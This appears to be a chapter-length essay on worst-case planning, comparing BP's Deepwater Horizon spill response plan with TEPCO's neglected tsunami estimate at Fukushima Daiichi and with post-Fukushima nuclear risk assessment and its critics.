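On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. The well leaked for 87 days and released more than four million barrels of oil, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling.

BP's 582-page response plan for the Gulf had described a larger blowout, releasing up to 250,000 barrels a day, about four times the highest rate at Macondo. Federal rules required companies to plan for 30 days of flow, which at that rate came to 7.5 million barrels. The plan contained several worst cases for different kinds of site, and the one for an exploratory well was large enough to cover the Macondo spill. Some critics still accused BP of underestimating its worst case. EDF (2010), an environmental group, pointed to another scenario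 in the plan, which totalled only 177,400 barrels.

BP's claims about the response were much less realistic. Holly Doremus (2010), in *Another information gap in the Gulf*, compared them with the results after 11 weeks:

| | BP's plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oil flow | up to 250,000 barrels a day | about 60,000 barrels a day at first |
| Skimming from the surface | 491,721 barrels a day | 67,143 barrels in 11 weeks, or about 870 a day |
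| Oil reaching distant Gulf shores | 1 per cent chance within 30 days | tar balls at Galveston, Texas |

BP's ships and contractors had skimmed oil at less than one five-hundredth of the planned rate. The planned rate came from a standard formula, which took a fifth of the amount each skimmer's pump could handle in 24 hours. The formula was based on pump capacity and did not account for how quickly a slow boat could find and collect oil spread thinly over hundreds of miles of sea.

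A careful reader could have spotted problems in the plan. Doremus, a law professor, noticed that another scenario put the skimming capacity at 339,207 barrels a day, although there was storage for less than 300,000 barrels in total. BP also listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, as HuffPost's *BP's Response Plan Was A Joke, Group Charges* reported, although no walruses live there.

The most serious gap was in planning to stop a leak at the seabed. According to *BP's Role*, a passage from the official investigation reproduced by IADC, BP had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except by drilling a relief well, which takes months. Federal rules did not require operators to plan for stopping the flow. Engineers had to invent equipment while the well leaked, but it still captured about 17 per cent of the oil, compared with 3 per cent for skimming.

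Officials had approved the plan, and it met the regulations. BP had stated in a separate plan for the well that it "has the capability to respond, to the maximum extent practicable", to a worst-case spill, as quoted in HeraldNet's *BP’s spill plans badly flawed, analysis shows*. Federal rules defined "maximum extent practicable" as what the available technology and responders could manage in bad weather, so a company could keep this commitment and still recover very little oil.

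### Fantasy documents, and plans that work

Eleven years before the blowout, the sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Organisations write them for disasters that they have little experience of and probably could not control, such as a giant oil spill or a nuclear war. The planners may be sincere, but they often base their confidence on a smaller event that people know how to handle, and treat the disaster as a larger version of it. The plan then works mainly as a symbol, reassuring regulators and the public that someone is in charge.

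BP's plan fits this description closely. Oil companies knew how to skim small spills near the coast, so the planners multiplied the number of skimmers. EPA's worst-case calculation does not fit, because a plant owner only states how far the gas would go and does not promise to stop it. A plant owner who reports a frightening figure can therefore be more honest than a company that reports a smaller one with a reassuring plan.

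Clarke's argument is close to Perrow's theory of normal accidents and has a similar weakness, which is that a critic can call any failed plan a fantasy after a disaster. To be useful beforehand, the argument needs a test for identifying such plans. The obvious test is whether anyone has tried the plan at close to full scale.

In 1987 emergency services in Sioux City, Iowa, rehearsed the crash of an airliner larger than any that regularly used their airport, and then improved their arrangements. Two years later a crippled DC-10 with 296 people on board crashed there while trying to land, and 184 survived. The pilots' skill mattered most, and it helped that the local hospitals were changing shifts and had extra staff. But ambulances and helicopters were also already on their way when the aircraft hit the ground.

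A worst case can also lead an operator to remove the hazard. The Blue Plains sewage works in Washington kept chlorine in rail cars a few miles from the Capitol. Its managers had known the danger for years and already planned to replace the chlorine with a safer form of bleach. They stopped using the rail cars within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, because an attack on the works now seemed more likely.

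After the BP spill, BSEE (2012), the agency that now oversees offshore safety, encouraged companies to describe a specific strategy for each worst-case spill, which added to the paperwork. It also wanted proof that companies could close a leaking well on the seabed. In July 2012 it had an industry team lower a capping device through nearly 7,000 feet of water in the Gulf and lock it onto a test wellhead. The team succeeded, although no oil was flowing from the wellhead.

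## Fukushima and its investigations, 2011–2025

BP had planned for a bigger spill than the one it suffered, but had no workable way of dealing with one that size. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) also had a realistic estimate of the danger to its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In 2008 a calculation showed that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres above sea level, well above the ground on which four of the reactors stood. Managers asked for more research. On 11 March 2011, less than a year after the blowout in the Gulf, a tsunami flooded the site to a height of about 14 metres, and three reactors melted down.

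### From the earthquake to the blackout

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's north-east coast at 2.46 p.m. Three of Fukushima Daiichi's six boiling-water reactors, Units 1, 2 and 3, were running, and the other three were shut down for inspection. Control rods went into the running reactors and stopped the chain reactions.

In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), a commission appointed by parliament reconstructed what followed. The shaking cut off all electricity from outside the plant. A backup line from a neighbouring company could not supply Unit 1 because the sockets did not match. The plant's diesel generators started as designed.

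The highest wave arrived about 50 minutes after the earthquake. The seawater cooling pumps stood 4 metres above sea level, and the buildings of Units 1–4 at 10 metres. The water wrecked the pumps, poured into the buildings and flooded batteries, switchboards and most of the generators. Two generators stayed dry but were useless because their switchboards were under water. Of the plant's 13 generators, only one, at Unit 6, kept supplying power. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost the battery power for their gauges, valves and control room lights. Unit 3's batteries lasted until the early hours of 13 March.

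### Three meltdowns

TEPCO later calculated when each core ran short of water:

| Unit | Last cooling system to work | Top of the fuel uncovered | Fuel damage begins | Hydrogen explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolation condenser, until the flood | 11 March, 6.10 p.m. | 6.50 p.m. | 12 March, 3.36 p.m. |
| 3 | Steam-driven pumps, until 2.42 a.m. on 13 March | 13 March, 9.10 a.m. | 10.40 a.m. | 14 March, 11.01 a.m. |
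| 2 | Steam-driven pump, until about 1.25 p.m. on 14 March | 14 March, 5 p.m. | 7.20 p.m. | None |

Unit 1's isolation condenser was a tank of water that turned the reactor's steam back into water without a pump. It needed electricity only to move its valves. The operators had been opening and closing one valve to control the cooling, and it was closed when the flood came. The loss of battery power then made other valves close automatically, because the designers wanted the system to shut off if a pipe broke.

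The plant's emergency team believed until about midnight that the condenser was working, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013). Someone had reported steam coming from its pipe, and a water gauge that workers restored that evening gave a false reading. The team also assumed that the condenser would keep working through a power cut because it had no pump. By midnight, the core had been overheating for about five hours.

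Units 2 and 3 had pumps driven by the reactors' own steam. Unit 2's ran for almost three days, which the parliamentary commission attributed to good luck. When the pumps stopped, crews had to lower the pressure in the reactors and inject water from fire engines. They worked by flashlight among debris, and aftershocks interrupted them. The manual for severe accidents lacked parts of the diagrams they needed to vent the containments.

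Hydrogen from the hot cladding leaked into the upper floors of Units 1 and 3 and exploded. The explosions interfered with work at the neighbouring reactors. Hydrogen from Unit 3 also flowed through connected ducts into the building of Unit 4, whose reactor held no fuel, and exploded there on the morning of 15 March. At about the same time Unit 2's containment failed, which caused a large release.

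*TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) recounts how, on the second evening of the accident, a senior TEPCO figure told the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1. The prime minister had not yet approved the pumping. Yoshida ignored the order and continued.

The parliamentary commission estimated that the plant released about a sixth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl, measured in iodine equivalent. About 1,800 square kilometres of land was contaminated enough to give a person 5 millisieverts or more a year, about twice the average natural dose. The number of people forced from their homes peaked at 160,000, according to the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026).

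### One flood, several levels

The five levels of defence in depth are supposed to fail for different reasons. At Fukushima, level 1 protection against the sea consisted mainly of the height of the ground. Once the water rose above that height, it also disabled the gauges and controls of level 2 and the emergency pumps, generators and batteries of level 3.

TEPCO had added level 4 equipment between 1994 and 2002, including containment vents and connections that let one reactor draw electricity from a neighbouring one. The vents were hard to open without power, and the neighbouring reactors had none to supply.

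The off-site emergency response, level 5 of defence in depth, was also impaired. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that the earthquake had left the off-site emergency centre without power, and that only one of the prefecture's 24 fixed radiation monitors still worked. When the government ordered people within 3 kilometres to leave that evening, only a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew there had been an accident.

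When a flood hits generators and switchboards in low-lying rooms by the sea, the shared fraction of failures is close to 1, compared with the usual tenth. Adding generators in the same rooms would therefore have achieved nothing. Units 5 and 6 stood 3 metres higher, and Unit 6's surviving generator supplied both. TEPCO had considered connecting them to Units 1–4 but gave the work low priority because it expected such emergencies to be rare. The connection might not have helped anyway, because so many switchboards were under water.

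The Government of Japan (2012) acknowledged in a report to the IAEA that its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had failed to prevent common-cause failures from the tsunami.

TEPCO blamed the tsunami alone for the accident. The parliamentary commission suspected that the earthquake had also opened a small leak at Unit 1, partly because workers had seen water on the fourth floor of the reactor building. It also noticed that TEPCO had timed the waves at a gauge 1.5 kilometres offshore, so they would have reached the plant later, possibly after one generator had already failed. TEPCO later conceded in *Arrival times of tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station site* that the gauge's clock could have been wrong, and recalculated the times. Japan's new regulator sided with TEPCO on the main points in 2014. The dispute matters because a company could more plausibly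 call the tsunami unexpected than an earthquake. But it concerns only Unit 1, because Units 2 and 3 had working cooling for many hours after the earthquake, and the flood is enough to explain why they lost it.

### From 3 metres to 15.7

TEPCO's estimates of the highest tsunami it needed to consider changed several times:

| Date | Basis | Height above sea level |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest tsunami on record locally, from the 1960 earthquake in Chile | 3.1 m |
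| February 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.4–5.7 m |
| Spring 2008 | A large earthquake in the ocean trench off Fukushima | up to 15.7 m |
| In force in March 2011 | The society's method, updated | up to 6.1 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual flood | about 14–15 m |

The engineering society's method left out large earthquakes in the trench off Fukushima because the tsunami records contained none. Those records covered only about 400 years, while engineers were supposed to ignore only events rarer than once in a million years. The method seemed cautious because it gave heights about twice those of the largest tsunamis on record.

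In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench. It put the chance of one on any given stretch at about 6 per cent in 30 years, which is roughly one every 500 years. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary took a model of the earthquake that caused a deadly tsunami in 1896, moved it south to the sea off Fukushima and calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres.

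According to Okuyama, TEPCO's engineers had also estimated by summer 2008 that a tsunami would exceed the design height about once in 1,000 years and the 10-metre ground level once in tens of thousands of years. These probabilities are much lower than the government's, partly because the engineers averaged the opinions of experts who disagreed about the trench. By the end of 2010, the estimate for exceeding 10 metres had risen to slightly less than once in 10,000 years.

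Once water covered the site, losing the cores was close to certain. Nuclear engineers call this kind of threshold a cliff edge. If such a flood came once in 10,000 years, it alone would account for all the severe core damage that INSAG's target allows at existing plants, and it would threaten four reactors at once.

In 2002 and 2004, TEPCO published estimates that the containments of Units 1–4 would fail between 1.0 and 1.5 times in 100 million years. These estimates covered only faults inside the plant, not earthquakes or tsunamis. The chance of a flood that would probably breach the containments was thousands of times higher.

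### What managers did with the number

By the end of 2007, the tsunami engineers had decided to accept the government's view of the trench, and after the 2008 calculation they began studying breakwaters and seawalls. Their superiors were sceptical. Okuyama quotes Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager, as telling prosecutors that defences against a 15.7-metre tsunami had seemed "unrealistic". Yamashita admitted that he had no particular scientific grounds for this view. A seawall would have cost tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars.

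On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question and to keep the old design height in the meantime. Makoto Takao, one of the engineers, later testified that he "lost heart" at the meeting. Takao's manager saw the decision as "buying time".

The delay then led to further delay. In 2009 the tsunami engineers asked for a team from several departments, but a manager responsible for equipment objected that nobody could design protection without knowing the height of the water. TEPCO set up a working group in August 2010.

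Okuyama compares the case with the night before the Challenger launch. The cases differ because Thiokol's engineers were objecting to a launch the next morning, while Muto was commissioning a study of something that might not happen for centuries. Okuyama accepts that managers may overrule specialists after weighing cost and other opinions, provided they understand what the specialists have told them. Yoshida, who headed the department in 2008 before running the plant, later admitted to being "almost an amateur" on tsunamis.

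Watertight doors and barriers were an alternative to a seawall. In 2008–2009 the Japan Atomic Power Company, in which TEPCO held shares, put them on buildings at its Tokai No. 2 plant, down the coast from Fukushima, for 33 million yen (about $350,000). The tsunami was much lower at Tokai, so it did not test them. Such work at Fukushima would not have required anyone to settle the exact height of the water first. If it had reduced the chance of losing the cores in a flood from near certainty to one in ten, it would have cut the risk from tsunamis about tenfold.

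TEPCO was still worried about the official science days before the accident. On 3 March 2011 its staff met education ministry officials who were preparing a new government assessment that mentioned repeated huge tsunamis in the region. TEPCO asked them to change the wording, and five days later a new draft stated that the data were insufficient to tell whether one type of earthquake had recurred. TEPCO says it only wanted the text to be accurate. The company first gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March, four days before the flood.

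### What the investigators found

The parliamentary commission, the government, TEPCO and a private foundation each ran an inquiry. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of the four, describes deep mistrust between their sponsors. The inquiries still mostly agreed that preparation for the risk was poor, a safety culture was missing and regulation was weak, though TEPCO's differed on some points.

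The National Diet of Japan's commission was the harshest. After more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews, it called the accident "manmade". The regulator, NISA, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the commission concluded that the industry had captured NISA, which had come to serve the companies it was supposed to control. For example, NISA told the companies that they need not consider a complete loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. NISA did not hand over the evidence of this until the commission used its legal powers.

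TEPCO was also supposed to finish checking its plants against new earthquake rules by June 2009, but it moved its own deadline to January 2016. NISA knew the work was late and did not compel TEPCO to finish it sooner. These documents and dates are firmer evidence than general complaints about attitudes.

The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, went further and called the disaster "Made in Japan", blaming obedience and a reluctance to question authority. That explanation is weak, because the company that fitted watertight doors at Tokai was also Japanese, and American companies had neglected clear warnings before Three Mile Island and at Davis-Besse.

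The government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations judged in its interim report that the precautions against tsunamis and severe accidents had been inappropriate, and made recommendations for a new regulator. Its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) also covers TEPCO's competence and Japan's use of international safety standards. Okuyama quotes the committee's criticism that TEPCO's workforce was "vertically-segmented", so that people lacked an overview. The criticism fits the events of 2008 and 2009, when the people who understood tsunamis did not know reactors well and the reactor engineers waited for a number.

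When the IAEA reported on the accident in 2015, its director general, Yukiya Amano, blamed a widespread assumption that Japan's plants were so safe that such an accident was "simply unthinkable". Operators accepted this assumption and regulators did not challenge it (Dalton, *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was ‘Simply Unthinkable’, Says IAEA Fukushima Report*, 2015). The agency also found that responsibilities among the regulators were unclear, according to IndustryWeek's *Too Safe to Fail?* (2015).

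Several people at TEPCO had calculated the flood's height and frequency, so "unthinkable" is not quite the right word for it. The assumption of safety caused harm later, when their managers found the result too strange to act on.

### What TEPCO admitted

TEPCO's first inquiry, in June 2012, concluded that its staff could not possibly have imagined such an earthquake and tsunami. Critics called it self-justification, and TEPCO set up a task force to investigate again. In a presentation that October, TEPCO (2012) listed reasons why it had added no severe-accident measures after 2002. It had worried that new measures would make people living nearby think the existing plants were unsafe. It had also feared that admitting a need for them would help opponents in court, and that it might have to shut plants down until the work was finished. Its risk management committee had discussed tsunamis only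 as a threat to the plants' licences.

By this reasoning, the more confidently a company has told the public that its plants are safe, the harder it is to improve them. Scott Sagan had found that American officers played down nuclear mishaps for similar reasons.

The same fears affected how TEPCO studied accidents abroad. A storm flooded the Blayais plant in France in 1999, the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost all AC power in 2001, and a tsunami flooded seawater pumps at Madras in India in 2004. TEPCO concedes in its 2013 report that it studied mainly the causes of these events and gave little attention to what would happen if a plant lost power or cooling water, whatever the cause. It also missed a 2002 American order, issued after the 11 September attacks, that required plants to prepare for fires and explosions that destroyed large parts of a site. Those preparations closely resembled what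 Yoshida's crews had to improvise with fire engines and spare batteries.

An admission like this deserves some trust because it hurt the company. Okuyama reports that departments at headquarters opposed it because they feared it would betray former executives who might face lawsuits. But by then the government owned most of TEPCO, and the engineer who began the new inquiry believed the company could never run reactors again without a fuller apology. TEPCO's lawyers kept arguing in court that the company's precautions before the accident had been reasonable.

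### The prime minister's worst case

Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo, chair of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government advisory body, how much worse the crisis could get. Kondo delivered a scenario on 25 March, two weeks after the earthquake.

Beyond Nuclear's *Government envisioned Tokyo evacuation in worst-case scenario* describes a scenario that began with another reactor explosion, which would raise radiation so much that workers had to abandon the site. With nobody to add water, the pool of used fuel at Unit 4 would boil dry. BMK, an Austrian ministry, writes that a fire there would have released more than four-fifths of the radioactive inventory.

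According to the report, a copy of which The Japan Times (2012) obtained, people living as far as 170 kilometres away might have had to leave permanently. The government would have had to help anyone who wanted to move from areas up to 250 kilometres away, including central Tokyo. The actual evacuation order extended 20 kilometres. Estimates of the number of people in the larger zones range from 30 million around Tokyo (The Japan Times, 2021) to 50 million for the whole area (BMK).

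Kondo's scenario set out a sequence of events and a measure of harm, but it was not a forecast. In an interview with The Japan Times (2012), Kondo called it "total fiction" and an overstatement that assumed wind blowing towards Tokyo, and said that workers had since taken steps to prevent it. The pool at Unit 4 never dried out, partly by luck, because water had leaked into it from the flooded space above the reactor next to it.

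The scenario depended on workers leaving the site, which earlier worst-case analyses of reactors had hardly considered. An accident at one reactor could make the site too dangerous for the crews cooling all the other fuel. Such a withdrawal was plausible. On the night of 14 March TEPCO's president asked the government about withdrawing staff, and Kan understood him to mean everyone and refused. BMK states that TEPCO's managers did consider leaving the site entirely, but the parliamentary commission found no evidence of such a plan.

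A small group of officials saw the document and decided to keep it secret because it was "so shocking", according to Common Dreams' *Japanese Govt Kept Secret Worst-Case Scenario Post-Fukushima* (2012), which relays the Kyodo news agency. The Korea Times' *Japan kept silent on worst nuclear crisis scenario* (2012) adds that they feared widespread panic. The press reported an outline in December 2011, and government minister Goshi Hosono released the document on 6 January 2012, according to the Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *Government envisioned Tokyo evacuation in worst-case scenario*. Quintana links the secrecy to the discovery that a task force led by the prime minister had kept no records of its meetings.

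The Daily Herald's *Japan official faults nuke design, defends secrecy* reports that Kondo defended the secrecy by saying the authorities would have had a week or two to widen the evacuation zone. That is a fair reason not to announce an evacuation on 25 March, but a less convincing one for keeping the document secret until the following January. To widen the zone, officials who had struggled to inform one small town would have had to move tens of millions of people with no plan.

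### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

TEPCO's defenders have a serious case. No one had recorded a large tsunami from the trench off Fukushima. Experts disagreed about the government's 2002 assessment, and the national disaster council did not use it for its own planning. A separate TEPCO calculation, based on a tsunami that struck the region in 869, gave a height of about 9 metres, which would not have covered the site. The 15.7-metre figure assumed a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, whereas the actual earthquake was magnitude 9.0 and released about 16 times as much energy. The estimate was therefore close to the height of the actual tsunami partly by coincidence.

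In June 2022, Japan's Supreme Court cleared the state of liability to evacuees, reasoning that a seawall built for the 2008 tsunami estimate would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami, which was larger and struck the site from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that watertight buildings could have prevented the accident. A lower court in Maebashi had similarly concluded in 2017 that raising air vents and moving generators and switchboards could have prevented it.

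Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for damage even if it was not negligent, but the cases against individual executives depended on what they should have known. Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' panel overruled them, and three former executives went on trial for negligence over the deaths of hospital patients during the evacuation. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019. It reasoned that only stopping the reactors would have been certain to prevent the accident, and that the evidence for a tsunami above 10 metres had not been strong enough to require a shutdown. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and the former vice-president Ichiro Takekuro final. The third defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in 2024.

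Shareholders brought a civil case on TEPCO's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered those three and the former president Masataka Shimizu to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, then about $95 billion. The court found the government's assessment reliable enough to act on, and thought that making the buildings watertight could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in June 2025, holding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami on the evidence they had.

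Much of the disagreement between these courts comes from their considering different precautions. Shutting down a plant that supplies a large city requires much stronger evidence than installing watertight doors for a few hundred thousand dollars. A disputed assessment with a calculated chance of one in 10,000 a year may well not be enough to justify a shutdown. The acquittals therefore do not show that TEPCO was right to leave the doors as they were.

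## Nuclear accident analysis after Fukushima, 2011–2026

Before the accident, TEPCO's managers put off protecting Fukushima Daiichi against tsunamis while they waited for experts to settle how high one could be. Afterwards, regulators looked for ways to check plants without settling such questions first, and they asked designers of new reactors to plan for a melted core. Some critics have since argued that nobody should trust the industry's accident estimates, while other critics of them have argued that fear of the worst case has itself killed people.

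### Stress tests and portable pumps

Two weeks after the earthquake, European Union leaders called for "stress tests" of every nuclear plant in the EU. Switzerland and Ukraine also took part. Operators had to assume that an earthquake or flood exceeded what the plant was designed to withstand, and that safeguards then failed one after another, however unlikely that was. They might assume the loss of the outside grid, then the main diesel generators, then the backup generators, and calculate how long the batteries and remaining water would keep the fuel cool. They also looked for "cliff edges", thresholds beyond which a slightly worse event would do much more damage, such as ground level for the flood at Fukushima Daiichi.

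In a stress test, analysts identify what would make a plant fail before estimating how likely that is. A stress test of Fukushima Daiichi in 2008 would probably have drawn attention to the need for watertight doors, which TEPCO never fitted.

The European Commission summed up the results in October 2012. At four reactors, operators would have less than an hour to restore cooling if they lost all power or their source of cooling water. At 81 reactors, the emergency equipment was not stored where it would survive widespread destruction. The Commission expected the improvements to cost €10–25 billion in total.

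The tests had no pass mark, so each country decided how many hours of cooling were enough. They also left out evacuation plans and sabotage, and relied heavily on the operators' own calculations, which foreign experts reviewed during short visits.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concentrated on equipment. In March 2012 it ordered every plant to prepare for losing all AC power and its normal source of cooling water at the same time. Plants bought portable pumps and generators and stored them away from the permanent ones. The industry also set up two depots, near Memphis and Phoenix, that could deliver more within 24 hours. Separate storage should lower the fraction of failures that affect both permanent and portable equipment, but crews still have to connect the hoses and cables by hand, perhaps in the dark after an earthquake.

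The protection this equipment gives depends on the flood or earthquake its owners plan for. After Fukushima, the NRC told plants to recalculate those hazards, and its staff drafted a rule requiring plants to protect the equipment against the recalculated hazards. In 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to drop that requirement and deal with the higher hazards plant by plant. The two dissenters thought the majority had discarded a central lesson of the accident.

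### Designing for accidents beyond the design basis

The IAEA's 2012 design standard requires designers of new plants to plan for certain accidents beyond the design basis, called design extension conditions. *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, by Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud of the French electricity company Électricité de France, divides these into three groups: combinations of several failures, natural events worse than those in the design basis, and accidents that melt the fuel. Analysts can use realistic assumptions to study these accidents, whereas they must use deliberately unfavourable ones for design-basis accidents.

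The EPR, a large reactor of French and German design, has a core catcher of about 170 square metres. If the core melts through the reactor vessel, it flows into the catcher and spreads out, and water cools it.

In new plants, the equipment designers rely on to prevent a core melt should belong to a different level of defence from the equipment for controlling one, though crews in a real accident may use whatever still works. Veneau and colleagues think designers could follow either the IAEA or European regulators on where level 4 begins, but that satisfying both would add to independence requirements that are already hard to meet.

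Some accidents would be too severe for any of this equipment to handle, so designers have to "practically eliminate" them. They list every way a large release could happen before people nearby had time to leave, then try to remove each one through the design, and finally gather evidence that any that remain are extremely unlikely. Under IAEA guidance, a calculated probability below some cut-off is not enough by itself.

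Calling high-pressure core melt, hydrogen explosion and sudden reactor vessel failure all "practically eliminated" hides large differences in the strength of the evidence. A core that melts at high pressure could blast debris into the containment, so designers add valves that lower the pressure first, and engineers can test these valves. To prevent a hydrogen explosion, designers can also install catalytic plates that combine hydrogen with oxygen and need no electricity. To prevent the vessel from splitting suddenly, they have only good steel, careful manufacture and inspection, and inspection failed at Davis-Besse.

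### A smaller worst case

While Europe was assessing how its plants would cope with the loss of safety functions, the NRC was finishing a new estimate of how a core melt would affect the public. It published the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) in 2012. The study covered Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia, the two plants that WASH-1400 had used as its models.

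Analysts chose sequences that seemed likely enough to matter, or that could send radioactive material around the containment. Most began with a blackout, meaning the loss of all AC power. In a long blackout the batteries work for several hours, and in a short one they fail at the start. The table shows what the study found if operators could not use their extra emergency equipment:

| Plant | Sequence | Times per million reactor-years | Release begins after |
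|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom | Long blackout | 3 | 20 hours |
| Peach Bottom | Short blackout | 0.3 | 8 hours |
| Surry | Long blackout | 20 | 45 hours |
| Surry | Short blackout | 2 | 25 hours |
| Surry | Short blackout, then a steam generator tube breaks | 0.4 | 3.5 hours |
| Surry | Reactor water escapes through a low-pressure pipe outside the containment | 0.03 | 13 hours |

The last of these is the sequence with two untested valves that had dominated the risk of large releases in WASH-1400.

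The modelled accidents developed more slowly than earlier studies had assumed, and less material escaped because more of it stuck to surfaces inside the plant. The analysts assumed that nearly everyone within ten miles would leave, and they calculated almost no early deaths. In the two worst Surry sequences, a person living within ten miles had about a 3 in 10,000 chance of later dying of cancer from the accident. Operators who used the portable equipment bought after the attacks of 11 September 2001 prevented core damage in most sequences and delayed or reduced the release in the others.

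These results deserve more weight than WASH-1400's because analysts had thirty more years of experiments on molten fuel to draw on. But the study reported the average risk to one person, and a small average risk can still mean many deaths. If 2 million people each faced a 1 in 20,000 risk of death, about 100 would die. The study also considered one reactor at a time and left out the pools of used fuel, although both sites have two working reactors and the Fukushima accident involved several at once.

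### Comparing estimates with the record

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five cores had melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. One flood caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so it makes sense to count them as a single event. That gives three independent events, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. With so few events the rate is very uncertain, and the 95 per cent range runs from about one per 1,700 to one per 23,000 reactor-years.

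Assessments of existing plants usually put core damage somewhere between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 reactor-years. If every reactor had the same rate, the chance of seeing at least three events by 2011 would have been:

| True rate, one per | Events expected | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 reactor-years | 1.45 | 18% |
| 20,000 reactor-years | 0.73 | 4% |
| 50,000 reactor-years | 0.29 | 0.3% |
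| 100,000 reactor-years | 0.15 | 0.05% |

The record is therefore compatible with reactors that only just met INSAG's target for existing plants, and hard to reconcile with much safer ones. However, ending the count in 2011 biases the estimate upward, because people make this calculation after accidents. Reactors have since run for about 6,500 reactor-years without another core melt. Including those years lowers the rate to about one per 7,000 reactor-years, with a range from one per 2,400 to one per 34,000.

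The calculation also treats very different reactors as if they were the same. Chernobyl's RBMK had faults that no Western reactor shared. Three Mile Island happened before the industry changed how it trained operators, and Fukushima Daiichi's published estimates had left out tsunamis. A few bad plants can dominate an average. If a tenth of reactors each melted down once in 1,000 years and the rest never did, the average would be one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years, and an accurate assessment of a typical plant would look far too optimistic by comparison.

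The United States has a more uniform set of reactors and has had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years. But with only one event, the estimated melt rate ranges from about one per 900 reactor-years to one per 200,000, which is too wide to test anything. Analysts have to choose between a large sample of mixed reactors and a small sample of similar ones.

### Downer's objection

The sociologist John Downer thinks this problem has no solution. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) applies the argument to the AP1000, an American reactor. Its manufacturer, Westinghouse, expects a core melt once in 2.4 million reactor-years and a large release once in 27 million. By the 3/N rule of thumb, confirming the first figure from experience would take about 7 million reactor-years without a core melt, or 18,000 years for a fleet of 400 AP1000s.

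Engineers usually learn how reliable a machine is by counting its failures, but for a reactor they have to work it out from tests of the parts and a model of how the parts interact. Small mistakes in such a model matter little if the machine fails once in a hundred uses, but if it is supposed to fail once in millions of years, almost any mistake could matter more than everything in the calculation. Downer and Ramana add that something engineers don't know about a reactor can make it more likely to fail as well as making their estimate wrong, whereas a weather forecaster's ignorance does not make rain more likely.

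The AP1000's emergency cooling illustrates the difficulty of estimating a new design's risk. A tank on the roof pours water over the steel containment, and rising warm air draws in cool air through openings in the outer building. This works for about three days without electricity, which would have been a great advantage at Fukushima. But the industry has decades of experience with pumps and very little with this arrangement. Arnold Gundersen, a former industry executive who became a critic, has argued that the openings make a leak more likely and more harmful. The AP1000 may well be safer than older designs, but its risk estimate may also be less certain.

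In a 2014 article, Downer also described how people defend the estimates after an accident. They can argue that the assessment never ruled the accident out, that the plant was unlike others, that its staff broke the rules, or that the industry has since fixed the problem. Soviet officials and Western experts used most of these arguments about Chernobyl.

There can be good reasons to exclude an accident when estimating a reactor's risk. For example, an RBMK accident shouldn't count against a reactor that doesn't share the RBMK's control rod design. But people look for reasons to exclude accidents and rarely look for reasons to exclude years of safe operation. Anyone who excludes Fukushima because its generators were badly placed should also exclude the accident-free years of other plants with badly placed generators.

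Risk analysts reply that they use the assessments mainly to find weak points and compare designs, and that the NRC also requires defence in depth and safety margins whatever the total calculated risk. They add that component failures are frequent enough to provide real data, and that precursors such as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse provide more. Engineers can also make something reliable without knowing exactly how reliable it is, by building it much stronger than it needs to be.

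Downer and Ramana overstate part of their case. They call it almost nonsensical to give a tiny chance of failure with only 80 per cent confidence, but risk analysts routinely do something like this when they estimate how often an accident happens and, separately, how far off that estimate might be. Downer and Ramana also write that assessments of approved reactors "always categorically dismiss" accidents like Fukushima. Yet American planners used WASH-1400's core melts when they chose ten miles as the distance for evacuation plans, and the EPR has a chamber for a molten core.

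The replies justify using the method to compare designs, but not believing a figure of once in 2.4 million years, because an error range covers only the accidents that analysts included in the model.

### Deaths from caution

Other critics think regulators and the public pay too much attention to the worst case. Japanese officials attribute more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster, such as interrupted medical care and years in temporary housing. Some of these people had fled the tsunami rather than the reactors, but the nuclear evacuation accounts for many of the deaths. The government has accepted that radiation caused one death, that of a plant worker who had lung cancer.

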